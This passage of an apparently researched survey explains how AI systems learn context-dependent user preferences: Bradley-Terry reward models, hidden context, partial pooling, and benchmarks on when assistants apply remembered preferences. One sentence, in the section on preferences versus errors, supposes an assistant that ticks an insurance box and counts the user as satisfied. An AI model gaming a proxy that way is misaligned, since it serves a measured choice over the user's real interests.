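Easy cases can separate inattention from real uncertainty. Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost never changed their answers on cases that everyone agreed about, so a person who wavers on those is probably not paying attention. Someone who wavers only on the hard cases has shown that she finds them close, and it makes more sense to keep her answers and record the uncertainty than to remove her. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend using clear cases to decide how much variation to tolerate, and they also favour letting raters answer "unsure". They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a model trained on the data.

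For routine work, they recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of the questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat, so that each person answers 15 to 20 questions twice. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank everyone else by consistency. With 20 repeated questions, a person who changes their answer 18 per cent of the time in the long run could easily change 10 or 25 per cent of them.

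Ruth's assistant can learn much of this from her ordinary choices. If she has accepted blunt edits on 18 of 20 reports and gentle ones on 9 of 10 letters, errors are very unlikely to explain the difference. The two drafts of her retirement speech, one with blunt edits and one with gentle ones, are too few to show a preference. The assistant could offer her both kinds of edit for the same paragraph of the speech on two different days. If her choice changes and she can't say why, the assistant should not record either choice as her preference for speeches.

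## How a learning system can represent preferences that depend on context

An assistant that watches Ruth accept and reject edits has to turn her choices into a rule for the next document. The usual method gives each option a score, called its utility, and adjusts the scores to best predict her choices. Chatbot developers do much the same in RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, and a program called a reward model learns from their comparisons how to score new replies. The scores can vary with the context only if the designer includes the context in the model.

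### From choices to scores

The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If u(a) and u(b) are the utilities of options a and b, the chance that a person chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two utilities. With no gap, she chooses each option half the time. With a gap of 1, she chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95 per cent. The formula therefore allows for some noise in her choices, and for more of it when the options are close. Solving it for the gap gives u(a) − u(b) = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a system can calculate the gap from how often she chooses each option.

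Suppose Ruth picks blunt edits for 90 per cent of her reports and 20 per cent of her letters.

| Data used | Blunt edits chosen | Utility of blunt minus gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Letters only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 55% | 0.20 |
| Both, ten reports for every letter | 84% | 1.63 |

With equal numbers of reports and letters, pooling makes her look almost indifferent in both contexts, although she has a clear preference in each. An assistant that always picks the edit with the higher score would then edit everything bluntly, which is wrong for four letters in five. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 55 per cent more precise. The pooled figure could also mislead anyone checking data quality, since a person who chooses blunt edits 55 per cent of the time looks much like someone who answers at random.

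### What a pooled score measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general account of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the kind of document, the day of the week, who is answering, or the instructions she received.

They proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, if the data cover all pairs of options equally. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60 per cent of Ruth's documents are reports and 40 per cent are letters, and the assistant can also correct only the spelling. For reports, she prefers blunt edits to gentle ones and gentle ones to spelling only. For letters, she prefers gentle edits to spelling only, and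 spelling only to blunt edits. If she always chooses what she prefers, the pooled data look like this:

| Option | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against spelling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Spelling only | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Gentle edits rank first, although she prefers blunt edits to gentle ones for most of her documents. Blunt edits would have ranked first if the data had included only these two kinds. The edits she gets therefore depend on whether the data include a third option that she never likes best.

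Pooled comparisons also don't show how much each choice matters. Suppose a blunt edit is worth 1 unit of utility more to her than a gentle one on a report, but 10 units less on a letter. If 60 per cent of her documents are reports, she will prefer the blunt edit in 60 per cent of comparisons, even though blunt edits would leave her 3.4 units worse off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

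They tested the effect on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of replies by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 3.7 per cent of the time. A model trained on both, without labels showing which standard the raters had used, did so 25.1 per cent of the time.

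Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something outside the data affects the answers. In one version of the method, the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. Judging replies by the low end of their range also made the model safer. In the better of two versions, it scored the harmful reply higher 13.4 per cent of the time and was only two points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. In Ruth's case, a wide range of scores for blunt edits would be a sign to the designer that the model lacks some information, but it would not show how the assistant should edit Sunday's letter.

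### Separate models and context variables

If the system records the kind of document, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate model to each kind. With enough data, this gives the correct gaps of 2.20 and −1.39, but each model learns only from its own context. After 200 reports and three letters, the assistant would have a good estimate of the person's preferences for reports but almost no information about their preferences for letters.

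The alternative is one model with the context as an input. Let L be 1 for a letter and 0 for a report. Then

utility of blunt minus gentle = 2.2 − 3.6 × L.

With only one context variable, this is the same as having two separate models. It has an advantage when there are several. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the reader is family and whether the deadline is today, make 1,024 possible contexts. Separate models would need data from each context, whereas a formula that adds up the features' effects needs only eleven numbers. But the formula assumes that the effects do add up, so it needs an extra term if, for example, a deadline makes Ruth want blunter edits on reports but no edits at all on letters.

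The designer also has to choose the right variable. Ruth has edited all her reports at the office and all her letters at home, so "at home" would predict her past choices just as well as "letter". But the two variables make opposite predictions when she writes a letter to her aunt at the office. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models and learns from the prompt how much weight to give each, so the designer doesn't have to choose a variable by hand. However, it still can't separate two features that have always occurred together.

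Some evidence suggests that dividing training data by context can work better than dividing it by person. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a language model, on data from ten invented users. Three adapters for work, family and health produced text slightly closer to the reference answers than ten adapters for the individual users did. The context adapters scored 0.306 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.279 for the user adapters and 0.092 for the model without an adapter. They did better even though the program that chose among them picked the right one only 72 per cent of the time. Each context adapter had more data to learn from than each user adapter. However, word overlap does not show whether a plan met the user's wishes, and real users may have less in common than invented ones.

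### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one model for all contexts and a separate model for each. The course slides *Hierarchical Models* describe its assumption that the cases have something in common but also differ somewhat. For a new context, the system starts with an estimate based on other contexts and adjusts it as data from the new one come in.

Suppose Ruth has chosen blunt edits for 27 of 30 reports and is about to write her first letters. The system starts by assuming a 90 per cent chance that she will want blunt edits, and gives this assumption the weight of four observations, as if it had already seen four letters. If she then chooses blunt edits for k of n letters, the new estimate is

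(4 × 0.90 + k) / (4 + n).

After one blunt choice in three letters, the estimate is 4.6 / 7, or about 66 per cent. After ten blunt choices in thirty letters, it is 13.6 / 34, or 40 per cent.

| Letters so far | Letters only | All documents pooled | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no estimate | 90% | 90% |
| 1 blunt choice in 3 | 33% | 85% | 66% |
| 10 blunt choices in 30 | 33% | 62% | 40% |

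After three letters, the estimate has moved towards gentle edits but still favours blunt ones, which is reasonable because one unusual letter or a slip of the hand could have produced much of the difference. After thirty, it favours gentle edits. *Aspirin*, a worked example from medical statistics, explains that pulling an estimate towards the common average introduces some bias but makes the estimate more precise. Here the bias means that Ruth will get a few more bluntly edited letters than she would like before the assistant switches to gentle edits.

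The result depends heavily on the weight. The estimate after three letters would be 48 per cent if the first assumption counted as one observation, and 83 per cent if it counted as twenty. A system can learn the weight from data by measuring how much preferences usually differ between contexts. A tutorial for the statistics program Stan shows how to do this for yes-or-no data. If a person's choices vary widely between contexts, the estimate for each context should rely little on data from the others.

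One weight for everything would also be wrong. Among the Alcoa employees in an earlier section, one insurance choice was a fair guide to another but said almost nothing about pension investments. A system advising them should therefore let health insurance inform its estimate for dental insurance and largely ignore both when it comes to pensions. Ruth's reports and letters can't tell the system how much to borrow, because two contexts are too few to measure how much contexts vary. The system would need to see her in more contexts or use data from other people, as *PEBS* (2026) does when it applies partial pooling to people who rate AI replies. (A later section discusses what happens when a system combines the preferences of different people.)

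### Inferring the context before the preference

So far the system has been given the context, such as whether it was editing a report or a letter, but often it has to infer it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed first working out the context, then predicting the preference in that context. They noted that people agree only about 65 per cent of the time on which of two replies is better. One reason is that prompts leave so much out. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor or a patient is asking.

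Their argument for the split is a limit on the total error. Let Δ be the true utility gap, c the true context, ĉ the context that the system guesses, and d(c) the gap that it predicts for context c. Then

|Δ − d(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − d(c)| + |d(c) − d(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error the system would make if it were given the correct context, and the second is how much its prediction changes when it uses the wrong one. Suppose the true gap for a letter is −1.39, and the system predicts −1.00 for letters and 2.00 for reports. If it misclassifies a letter as a report, its error is 3.39, of which 0.39 comes from the first term and 3.00 from the second. Asking Ruth what she is writing would therefore reduce the error far more than improving the system's predictions about letters.

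Describing the context in more detail makes the person's preference easier to predict but the context harder to identify. In the extreme case, the context could be "she prefers the first reply", which would make prediction trivial and leave all the difficulty in identifying the context. This is a practical form of the emptiness problem, where any pattern of choice is coherent if the options are described finely enough. Pitis and colleagues expect the most useful contexts to have an intermediate level of detail, such as a description of a user that applies to many different prompts.

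To test the second step, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the preferred reply changes with the context. In one, a student wants an essay defending pineapple on pizza. The better essay for a nutrition class discusses vitamins and the history of the dish, while the better one for a business competition discusses sales. Without the context, every model they tested was right about half the time, as the design guaranteed. When a short sentence described what mattered, existing models were right 68 to 93 per cent of the time, and a small model trained on such examples reached 98.5 per cent. The small model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same source as the test.

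A system can also infer a lasting context from earlier choices. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo write a description of each user from some of that user's choices. Without a description, the trained model predicted the users' other choices correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 63.7 per cent with a description based on 2 choices and to 76.2 per cent with one based on 32. It was 80.3 per cent with the true profile, so 32 choices gave most of the benefit of knowing the profile itself.

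Some of these 2024 models ignored the context they received. One version of Llama 3, given a request for bad examples and instructions to rate poor replies more highly, still preferred the normally better reply in 86.5 per cent of the pairs in one dataset.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in reward models that receive a user's past comparisons along with the new replies. They swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that every reply the user had chosen now appeared as one she had rejected. The models should have reversed many of their predictions, but 86 per cent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Including the past comparisons had greatly improved accuracy in training, so the models did use them, but apparently they relied on clues such as the topics the user had asked about and made little use of which reply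 she had chosen. A rise in accuracy after adding a user's history therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues got better results by using each labelled comparison to adjust a small set of the model's weights for that user.

### Stable preferences with changing importance

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a kitchen. The robot can reach across the stove when it is off, but should keep its distance when the stove is hot. Learning a separate preference for each temperature would waste data, because the owner values safety over speed at every temperature. The temperature changes only how much the distance from the stove matters for safety.

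Their method keeps these two things apart. It starts with features that people can understand, such as the distance from the stove, and learns a calibrated version of each one, which takes the context into account. With a cold stove, every distance should get the same calibrated value. The total reward is then a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × calibrated feature 1 + w₂ × calibrated feature 2 + …

The weights represent the person's preferences and do not depend on the context. To learn the calibrated features, the robot shows the person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature. For example, it might ask whether it better keeps a safe distance from the laptop with a full cup or with an empty one. It learns the weights by asking which situation she prefers. If she later decides that speed matters more, the robot can keep the calibrated features and learn new weights.

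In simulations, this method reached the same accuracy as competing methods with a tenth as many questions about preferences. With five to ten such questions, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate. These figures exclude the 100 to 300 questions each method used beforehand to learn its features.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also had 12 people teach a simulated robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of the stove should affect its distance from the stove. Each person answered 100 questions about each feature. Without knowing which version was which, they then rated robots trained on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers, and preferred all three to a version that ignored the context. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off. For utensils, six people wanted roughly the same behaviour, and the other six wanted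 five different variants of it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A robot could start from the common pattern, but it would have to adjust to about half of its owners.

The method resembles Dietrich and List's model, in which a person has a fixed ranking of properties and the context determines which of those properties the person cares about. For Ruth, the value she places on thoroughness and on keeping her own voice would stay fixed. The system would calibrate how much of her voice an edit can remove in each context, which is very little in a quarterly report and a lot in a letter to her aunt. But the designer has to supply the features, so the system couldn't calibrate "keeps her voice" if nobody had thought to include it.

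### Learning from past conversations

Chatbot users rarely answer structured questions about single features and more often complain about a draft until it is right. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can learn context-dependent preferences from such conversations. One of its invented users is a researcher who wants classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen, because of earlier disagreements, and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park, who champions them.

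The test contains 756 histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. The simulated users reveal their preferences gradually, through complaints about the replies. The model must predict what the user will want from the new request. Recall measures how much of the true preference the answer includes, and precision measures how much of the answer is correct.

None of the ten models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a recall of 64.6 per cent and a precision of 49.1 per cent, for a combined score of 55.8. When the researchers showed the models only the conversations from the relevant context, most scores rose by 20 to 30 points, and the best reached 76.3. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right conversations. Of 50 poor answers inspected from DeepSeek-R1, 86 per cent used a preference from the wrong context. Llama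 3.1 made that mistake in 40 per cent of its poor answers and more often guessed from the new request alone. When given the true preference, nearly all the models wrote replies that satisfied it.

Most models did best on users who had changed their minds, although Kim and colleagues had expected these to be the hardest cases. The models tended to rely on the latest conversations, which for these users usually contained the current preference. Relying on the latest conversations would work badly for Ruth if she had written five reports since her last letter.

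Organising the history better can help. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tested five models on requests that left every preference unstated, so the models had to fill in the details from earlier sessions. They scored an average of 35 out of 100 when they read the full history, and 61 when a system first formed and checked explicit hypotheses about the user's preferences. *HabitusMem* stores each preference as a line of text with the evidence for it and the situations it covers. An order for oat milk can then stay tied to a single delivery, and the assistant can tell a habit with plenty of evidence from a guess based on one choice.

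Shah compared several ways of presenting a user's preferences to a model that planned trips, meetings and messages. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the plans matched the preferences.

| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| The five most similar past decisions | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
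| One merged profile | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| A separate profile for each context | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Separate profiles and a rule for conflicts between them | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Separate profiles worked best, but only with a rule for which context takes priority. With all three models, separate profiles without the rule did slightly worse than the merged profile. A request can belong to two contexts at once, like Ruth's speech for a colleague's retirement, and dividing her preferences into "work" and "personal" does not settle which set should take priority. The differences were small for the strongest model, which got a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks with separate profiles and the rule. The users were also invented, and someone had already sorted their tidy preferences by context, which a system would have to do itself in real conversations.

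*CUPID* tests whether a model can find the preference that applies in a given context. The next section discusses whether an assistant should act on a preference it has already stored, which *PairPref* tests.

### Why choices cannot separate preferences from errors

All these methods treat what a person reliably chooses in a context as what she wants there. She may instead be making the same mistake every time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a system can't distinguish the two from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

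They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. The system sees only the actions. At least three kinds of pair would produce Ruth's choices of edits:

1. She wants blunt reports and gentle letters, and she chooses what she wants.
2. She wants gentle reports and blunt letters, and she always chooses the opposite of what she wants.
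3. She wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed habit.

No further choice could rule out any of these pairs, because each one fits whatever she does. Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough planner.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that the principle fails here. A program for the second pair is the program for the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer. The absurd pairs are also among the simplest. In one of them, a person wants to do whatever she does and makes no mistakes. A realistic description would have to include the size of each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and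 for wine. A preference for simple explanations would therefore tend to select an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that a realistic description must be longer, but the result about opposite preferences does not depend on this.

Nobody seriously believes that Ruth wants the opposite of everything she chooses, so the result matters more in cases where reasonable people could disagree about what she wants. Suppose she takes full phone insurance 90 per cent of the time when the box is already ticked, and 20 per cent when a message tells her how much she could save. These are the same percentages as for her reports and letters, so the same formula fits, with a gap of 2.20 when the box is ticked and −1.39 when she sees the message. A reward model with the web page as its context variable would assign insurance a higher value for her when the box is ticked. It would predict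 her purchases well, but an assistant that used it to serve her could tick the box and count her as satisfied.

To avoid this, the designer has to treat the kind of document as part of what Ruth wants and the ticked box as an influence on how she chooses. The designer cannot tell which is which from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

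### Assumptions and data that help

A few modest assumptions remove most of the absurd explanations. The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that people choose what they want more often than not, which rules out the Ruth who always chooses the opposite of what she wants. But the formula also treats errors as random, so it counts a mistake she makes nine times out of ten as a strong preference. A designer can add particular biases to the model, as the early work on the diner and the vegetarian café did with temptation and false beliefs, but this helps only if the designer picks the right biases.

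Another useful assumption is that some features can't be reasons for a preference. Bernheim and Rangel's test for whether a feature belongs to the frame could identify them. Under their rule, the system would leave full cover and no cover unranked because Ruth's choices on the two web pages conflict. Averaging the two gaps instead would give 0.41 in favour of full cover, but relying on this figure means assuming that the ticked box and the message influence her equally strongly in opposite directions.

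Her own explanations can also help. What she says is more behaviour, and it fits the absurd explanations as well as her other behaviour does. It becomes evidence about her preferences once the designer assumes that people are usually sincere and know something about their own reasons. That assumption is sound enough for most purposes, though Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

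The data the assistant needs depends on what it is unsure about. For Ruth's edits, it needs her choices on a letter that she writes at the office. To find out whether she insures her phone because of a false belief, it needs to know how likely she thinks she is to break it, and whether she still buys the insurance after seeing the real odds. For the ticked box, the assistant would have to ask her about the conflict, because more purchases on the same two pages would add nothing. The designer would have to decide in advance how much her answer should count.

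## When an assistant should apply a remembered preference

Ruth's assistant may have learned correctly that she wants blunt edits on reports and gentle ones on letters, but still use this knowledge at the wrong moment. A preference's applicability is whether it should guide the choice at hand. As the first section explained, Ruth can hold a preference that does not apply to that choice.

Testing whether an assistant notices that a user no longer holds a preference is fairly simple. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives an assistant an older preference and a newer one that replaces it, and checks which one its answer follows. Controlling when a preference applies takes finer settings than keeping or deleting an entry. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026), each stored event has three separate permissions: whether the assistant may recall it when asked, which recommendations it may influence,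 and whether the assistant may treat it as a lasting preference. A one-off choice never gets the last permission, and a stated preference gets it only for the original task. Under these rules, the assistant could not turn Ruth's request for gentle comments on one nervous trainee's draft into a rule about all her reports.

### Coffee from the urn

The coffee drinker from the first section takes only hand-poured coffee, but the credit on his wristband covers only the self-serve urn. Lu and colleagues gave this case to Claude Opus 5 in two forms. When the model chose from four ready-made replies, it picked the one recommending the house drip coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told him to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another shop that pours by hand. Under the researchers' scoring, the written reply is a failure because it followed his preference and ignored his situation.

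The *PairPref* benchmark, published in September 2026, has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who wants mouth-numbing spice asks, "What should I order?" She is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second she is sharing her bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Other pairs change who the recommendation is for, how much time or money there is, or how the user feels. The model always receives the preference along with 15 other memories, so it does not have to search for the preference.

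In the choosing test, one reply follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one is off topic. Either departure counts as correct when the preference doesn't apply. In the writing test, an automatic judge (DeepSeek V4 Flash) decides whether each answer used the preference and whether it suited the situation. The researchers left out pairs in which a written answer hedged, for example by recommending one dish for eating alone and another for company. All eight models date from 2026.

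| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Both written answers appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
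| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

The written answers may be a little better than they look. When the preference doesn't apply, an answer fails if it relies on the preference even implicitly. In the noodle case, both acceptable ready-made replies suggest keeping chili oil on the side, which is a sensible way to serve two people from one bowl. A judge could easily count a written answer with the same suggestion as using the preference. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts on written answers with human ones, so the size of this error is unknown, but it would have to be very large to change the overall result.

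### Why choosing is easier than writing

The two tests use different scoring rules, so the 66 and 9 per cent figures can't be compared exactly. But on the pairs where a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it still used the preference in both of its written answers 72 to 92 per cent of the time, so differences in difficulty between pairs don't explain the gap.

The choosing test offers ready-made replies, one of which already fits the situation, so the model only has to recognise it. When the researchers removed all the stored memories and gave five of the models the same choices, the models still picked the preference-following reply in 30 to 40 per cent of the situations where it fitted and in only 2 to 3 per cent of those where it didn't. This gap is more than half as large as the one they achieved with the memories, so the test overstates how well they judge the preference itself.

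A model that writes its own answer has to come up with the alternative itself. The stored preference names a specific kind of coffee, whereas the situation only implies that he can't afford it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the preference as a requirement and look for ways around the obstacle, such as a walk to another shop. It may also confuse relevance with applicability. A preference about coffee is relevant whenever someone orders coffee, and a classifier that looked for relevance marked both situations relevant in 98.6 per cent of pairs. When the same classifier also judged applicability as a separate question, it marked the preference as applicable in 88 per cent of the situations where it fitted and 25 per cent of those where it didn't, which is about as good as the best models in the choosing test. A model might therefore do better if it decided whether the preference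 applies before writing, or if it drafted one answer with the preference and one without and then chose between them. The researchers propose both experiments but have not run them.

A stricter instruction, with an explanation that a preference can be true and still not apply, had mixed effects. In the choosing test, it reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5 to 3.6 per cent, but also its correct use from 76 to 68 per cent. In the writing test, GPT-6 Astra's share of appropriate pairs rose from 18 to 27 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

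### Jokes for the tax office

An instruction helped much more in *BenchPreS*, which Yoon and colleagues published in March 2026. It covers preferences about style, and the assistant writes to third parties such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Each of ten invented users has five preferences, for example to sound humorous, to use emojis or to be called "Rambo". In a typical one of the 39 writing tasks, fewer than two of the five are suitable. Two rates measure the result:

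- the misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model used anyway;
- the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that it used.

A model that ignored its memory would score 0 on both, and one that followed every preference everywhere would score 100 on both. The ten models, released between 2024 and early 2026, could all list the users' preferences perfectly when asked, but they still told jokes about rental history to a tenant-screening company and wrote up a legal dispute as a school newsletter.

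The table gives both rates for the four largest models, before and after an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Misapplied | Misapplied, with instruction | Properly applied | Properly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
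| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Yoon and colleagues report that models that properly apply more preferences also misapply more, so models seem to follow all preferences more or less strongly instead of selecting among them. Their comparison between models supports this only weakly. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.5 across all ten models, but it falls to under 0.1 without Mistral 7B, a small model that used few preferences. The four models in the table properly applied almost the same share of preferences but differed greatly in how many they misapplied. Better evidence is that switching on step-by-step reasoning raised both rates in two model families. With the selective instruction, however, one of these models did better on both rates with reasoning than without it.

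The instruction may have worked better here than in *PairPref* because the decision is simpler. Most people know that a loan application shouldn't contain emojis, and the model only has to leave them out. In the coffee case, it has to work out what the wristband implies and then recommend something else.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin when the memory system retrieves entries unrelated to the question. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six language models without memory and with four kinds of memory system. Memory lowered their scores by 26 to 61 per cent. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model with no memories can't bring them up in the wrong place. The comparison between memory systems is more useful. The elaborate ones, which summarise a user's character and link events, generally lowered scores more than plain text search did, although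 they did better in a separate test of recall. The systems retrieved memories even for questions unrelated to anything the user had talked about. The models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

Better retrieval would not fix the coffee case, because the memory is clearly relevant to the topic. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for something to help her sleep. They trace such errors to attraction bias, a model's tendency to reuse words and styles already in its input. Their benchmark, RPEval, requires a model to classify whether a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the correct label was "ignore", people chose it 86 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per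 cent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 for GPT-4.1, 12 for GPT-5 and 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the least capable of these four chose "ignore" least often.

The proposed remedy has the model list the user's possible intentions, imagine how she would have expressed each one, and favour those that match her actual words. If she had wanted her usual music, for example, she would probably have asked for "something I like", not for something to fall asleep to. On cases where a commercial assistant had failed, this method handled every stored preference correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the ordinary model. Reminding the model to consider whether each preference applied reduced the figure to 13 per cent, so such instructions, which succeeded in *BenchPreS*, do not work in every setting.

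### Asking the people whose memories they are

None of these benchmarks measures what real users want done with their own memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) comes closer. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with notes about their tastes and recent lives. For each question, they compared two replies from the same model, one written with access to their memories and one without.

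| Instruction to the model | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without memory | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers picked questions for which memory changed the reply a good deal, so the figures do not describe everyday use. Within that sample, pushing the model to personalise made people like the results less. In comparisons where people had a clear favourite, they chose the reply with memory 45 per cent of the time, but two automatic judges chose it 67 and 81 per cent of the time. A developer who trained an assistant on such judges would teach it to bring up memories more often than its users like.

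The researchers then trained a small model on people's clear preferences. It scores each pair of replies on 12 features and learns a weight for each. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data with 72.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for a language model asked directly. People liked replies whose personal assumptions the memories justified, and disliked those that assumed too much. But the strongest features were headings and length, which have nothing to do with memory.

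The paper compares its 72.8 per cent with how often people repeated their own strong preferences three days later, which was 73.9 per cent. That figure is not the ceiling. By the reasoning in the section on noise, two answers that agree 74 per cent of the time imply an error of about 15 per cent in each, so a perfect model could reach about 85 per cent. (Only 46 repeated comparisons lie behind this estimate.)

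### Who decides that a preference should give way

Every applicability score depends on someone's judgement of when a preference should not apply. For *BenchPreS*, three of its authors labelled each preference independently and kept only the cases on which they all agreed, which removed 5.7 per cent. They had already cut the list of writing tasks from 49 to 39, dropping tasks such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. These exclusions make the scores easier to interpret, but they remove the cases where a user would most need the assistant to judge well.

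For *PairPref*, GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another model checked them. Two people later reviewed 200 of the pairs, after the researchers had revised 107 of them. Both reviewers confirmed the intended labels for 180 pairs, and for 16 of the revised pairs both thought the preference applied in the opposite situation from the one intended. They agreed far less about replies, accepting exactly the same ones in only 62 per cent of situations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists for such labels.

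A user could reasonably reject some of the labels. The coffee drinker "rules out instant and chain coffee", so he might much prefer a pastry to a cup from the urn and think the written answer that failed the test was good advice. The labels are most defensible when the choice affects other people, as with the friend who can't eat chili, or when following the preference would defeat the user's own purpose, as with a joke that loses her a loan. The assistant should give the user more say than the benchmark does when only her own comfort is at stake, because the labels are least defensible there.

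### Four ways to respond

When it is unclear whether a stored preference applies, an assistant can follow it, set it aside without comment, set it aside and say so, or ask the person.

An assistant should follow a remembered preference for most requests, but the user may not notice what the preference has removed. In *Remembered as Brief*, five assistants answered everyday questions, such as where to put a generator so that it stays out of the rain. One stored line saying that the user preferred short, simple answers made all five leave out critical facts more often. The share of answers missing at least one such fact rose from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78 and 96 per cent of the answers with missing facts gave no sign that anything was missing. Gemini also gave a 23-word answer about the generator that kept the safety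 warning, so brevity did not require the omissions. The stored line also led some assistants to choose for the user on questions that depend on the user's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38 per cent of such cases, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 3 per cent.

The remembered preference may be one the user never stated. When someone mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms, the five assistants usually recorded this as a general trait. Four of them then left out critical facts more often on other topics.

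An assistant can silently set a preference aside when the user would expect it to and can see that it has. A user who likes to be called "Rambo" doesn't need a note explaining why her letter to an insurer is signed with her legal name. A short explanation is better when she couldn't tell from the answer, or might disagree. "I kept this mild because you're sharing" is quick to read and lets her reply that her friend has ordered something else. Explanations have drawbacks too, and Feng and colleagues count needless restatements of a user's preferences as an error.

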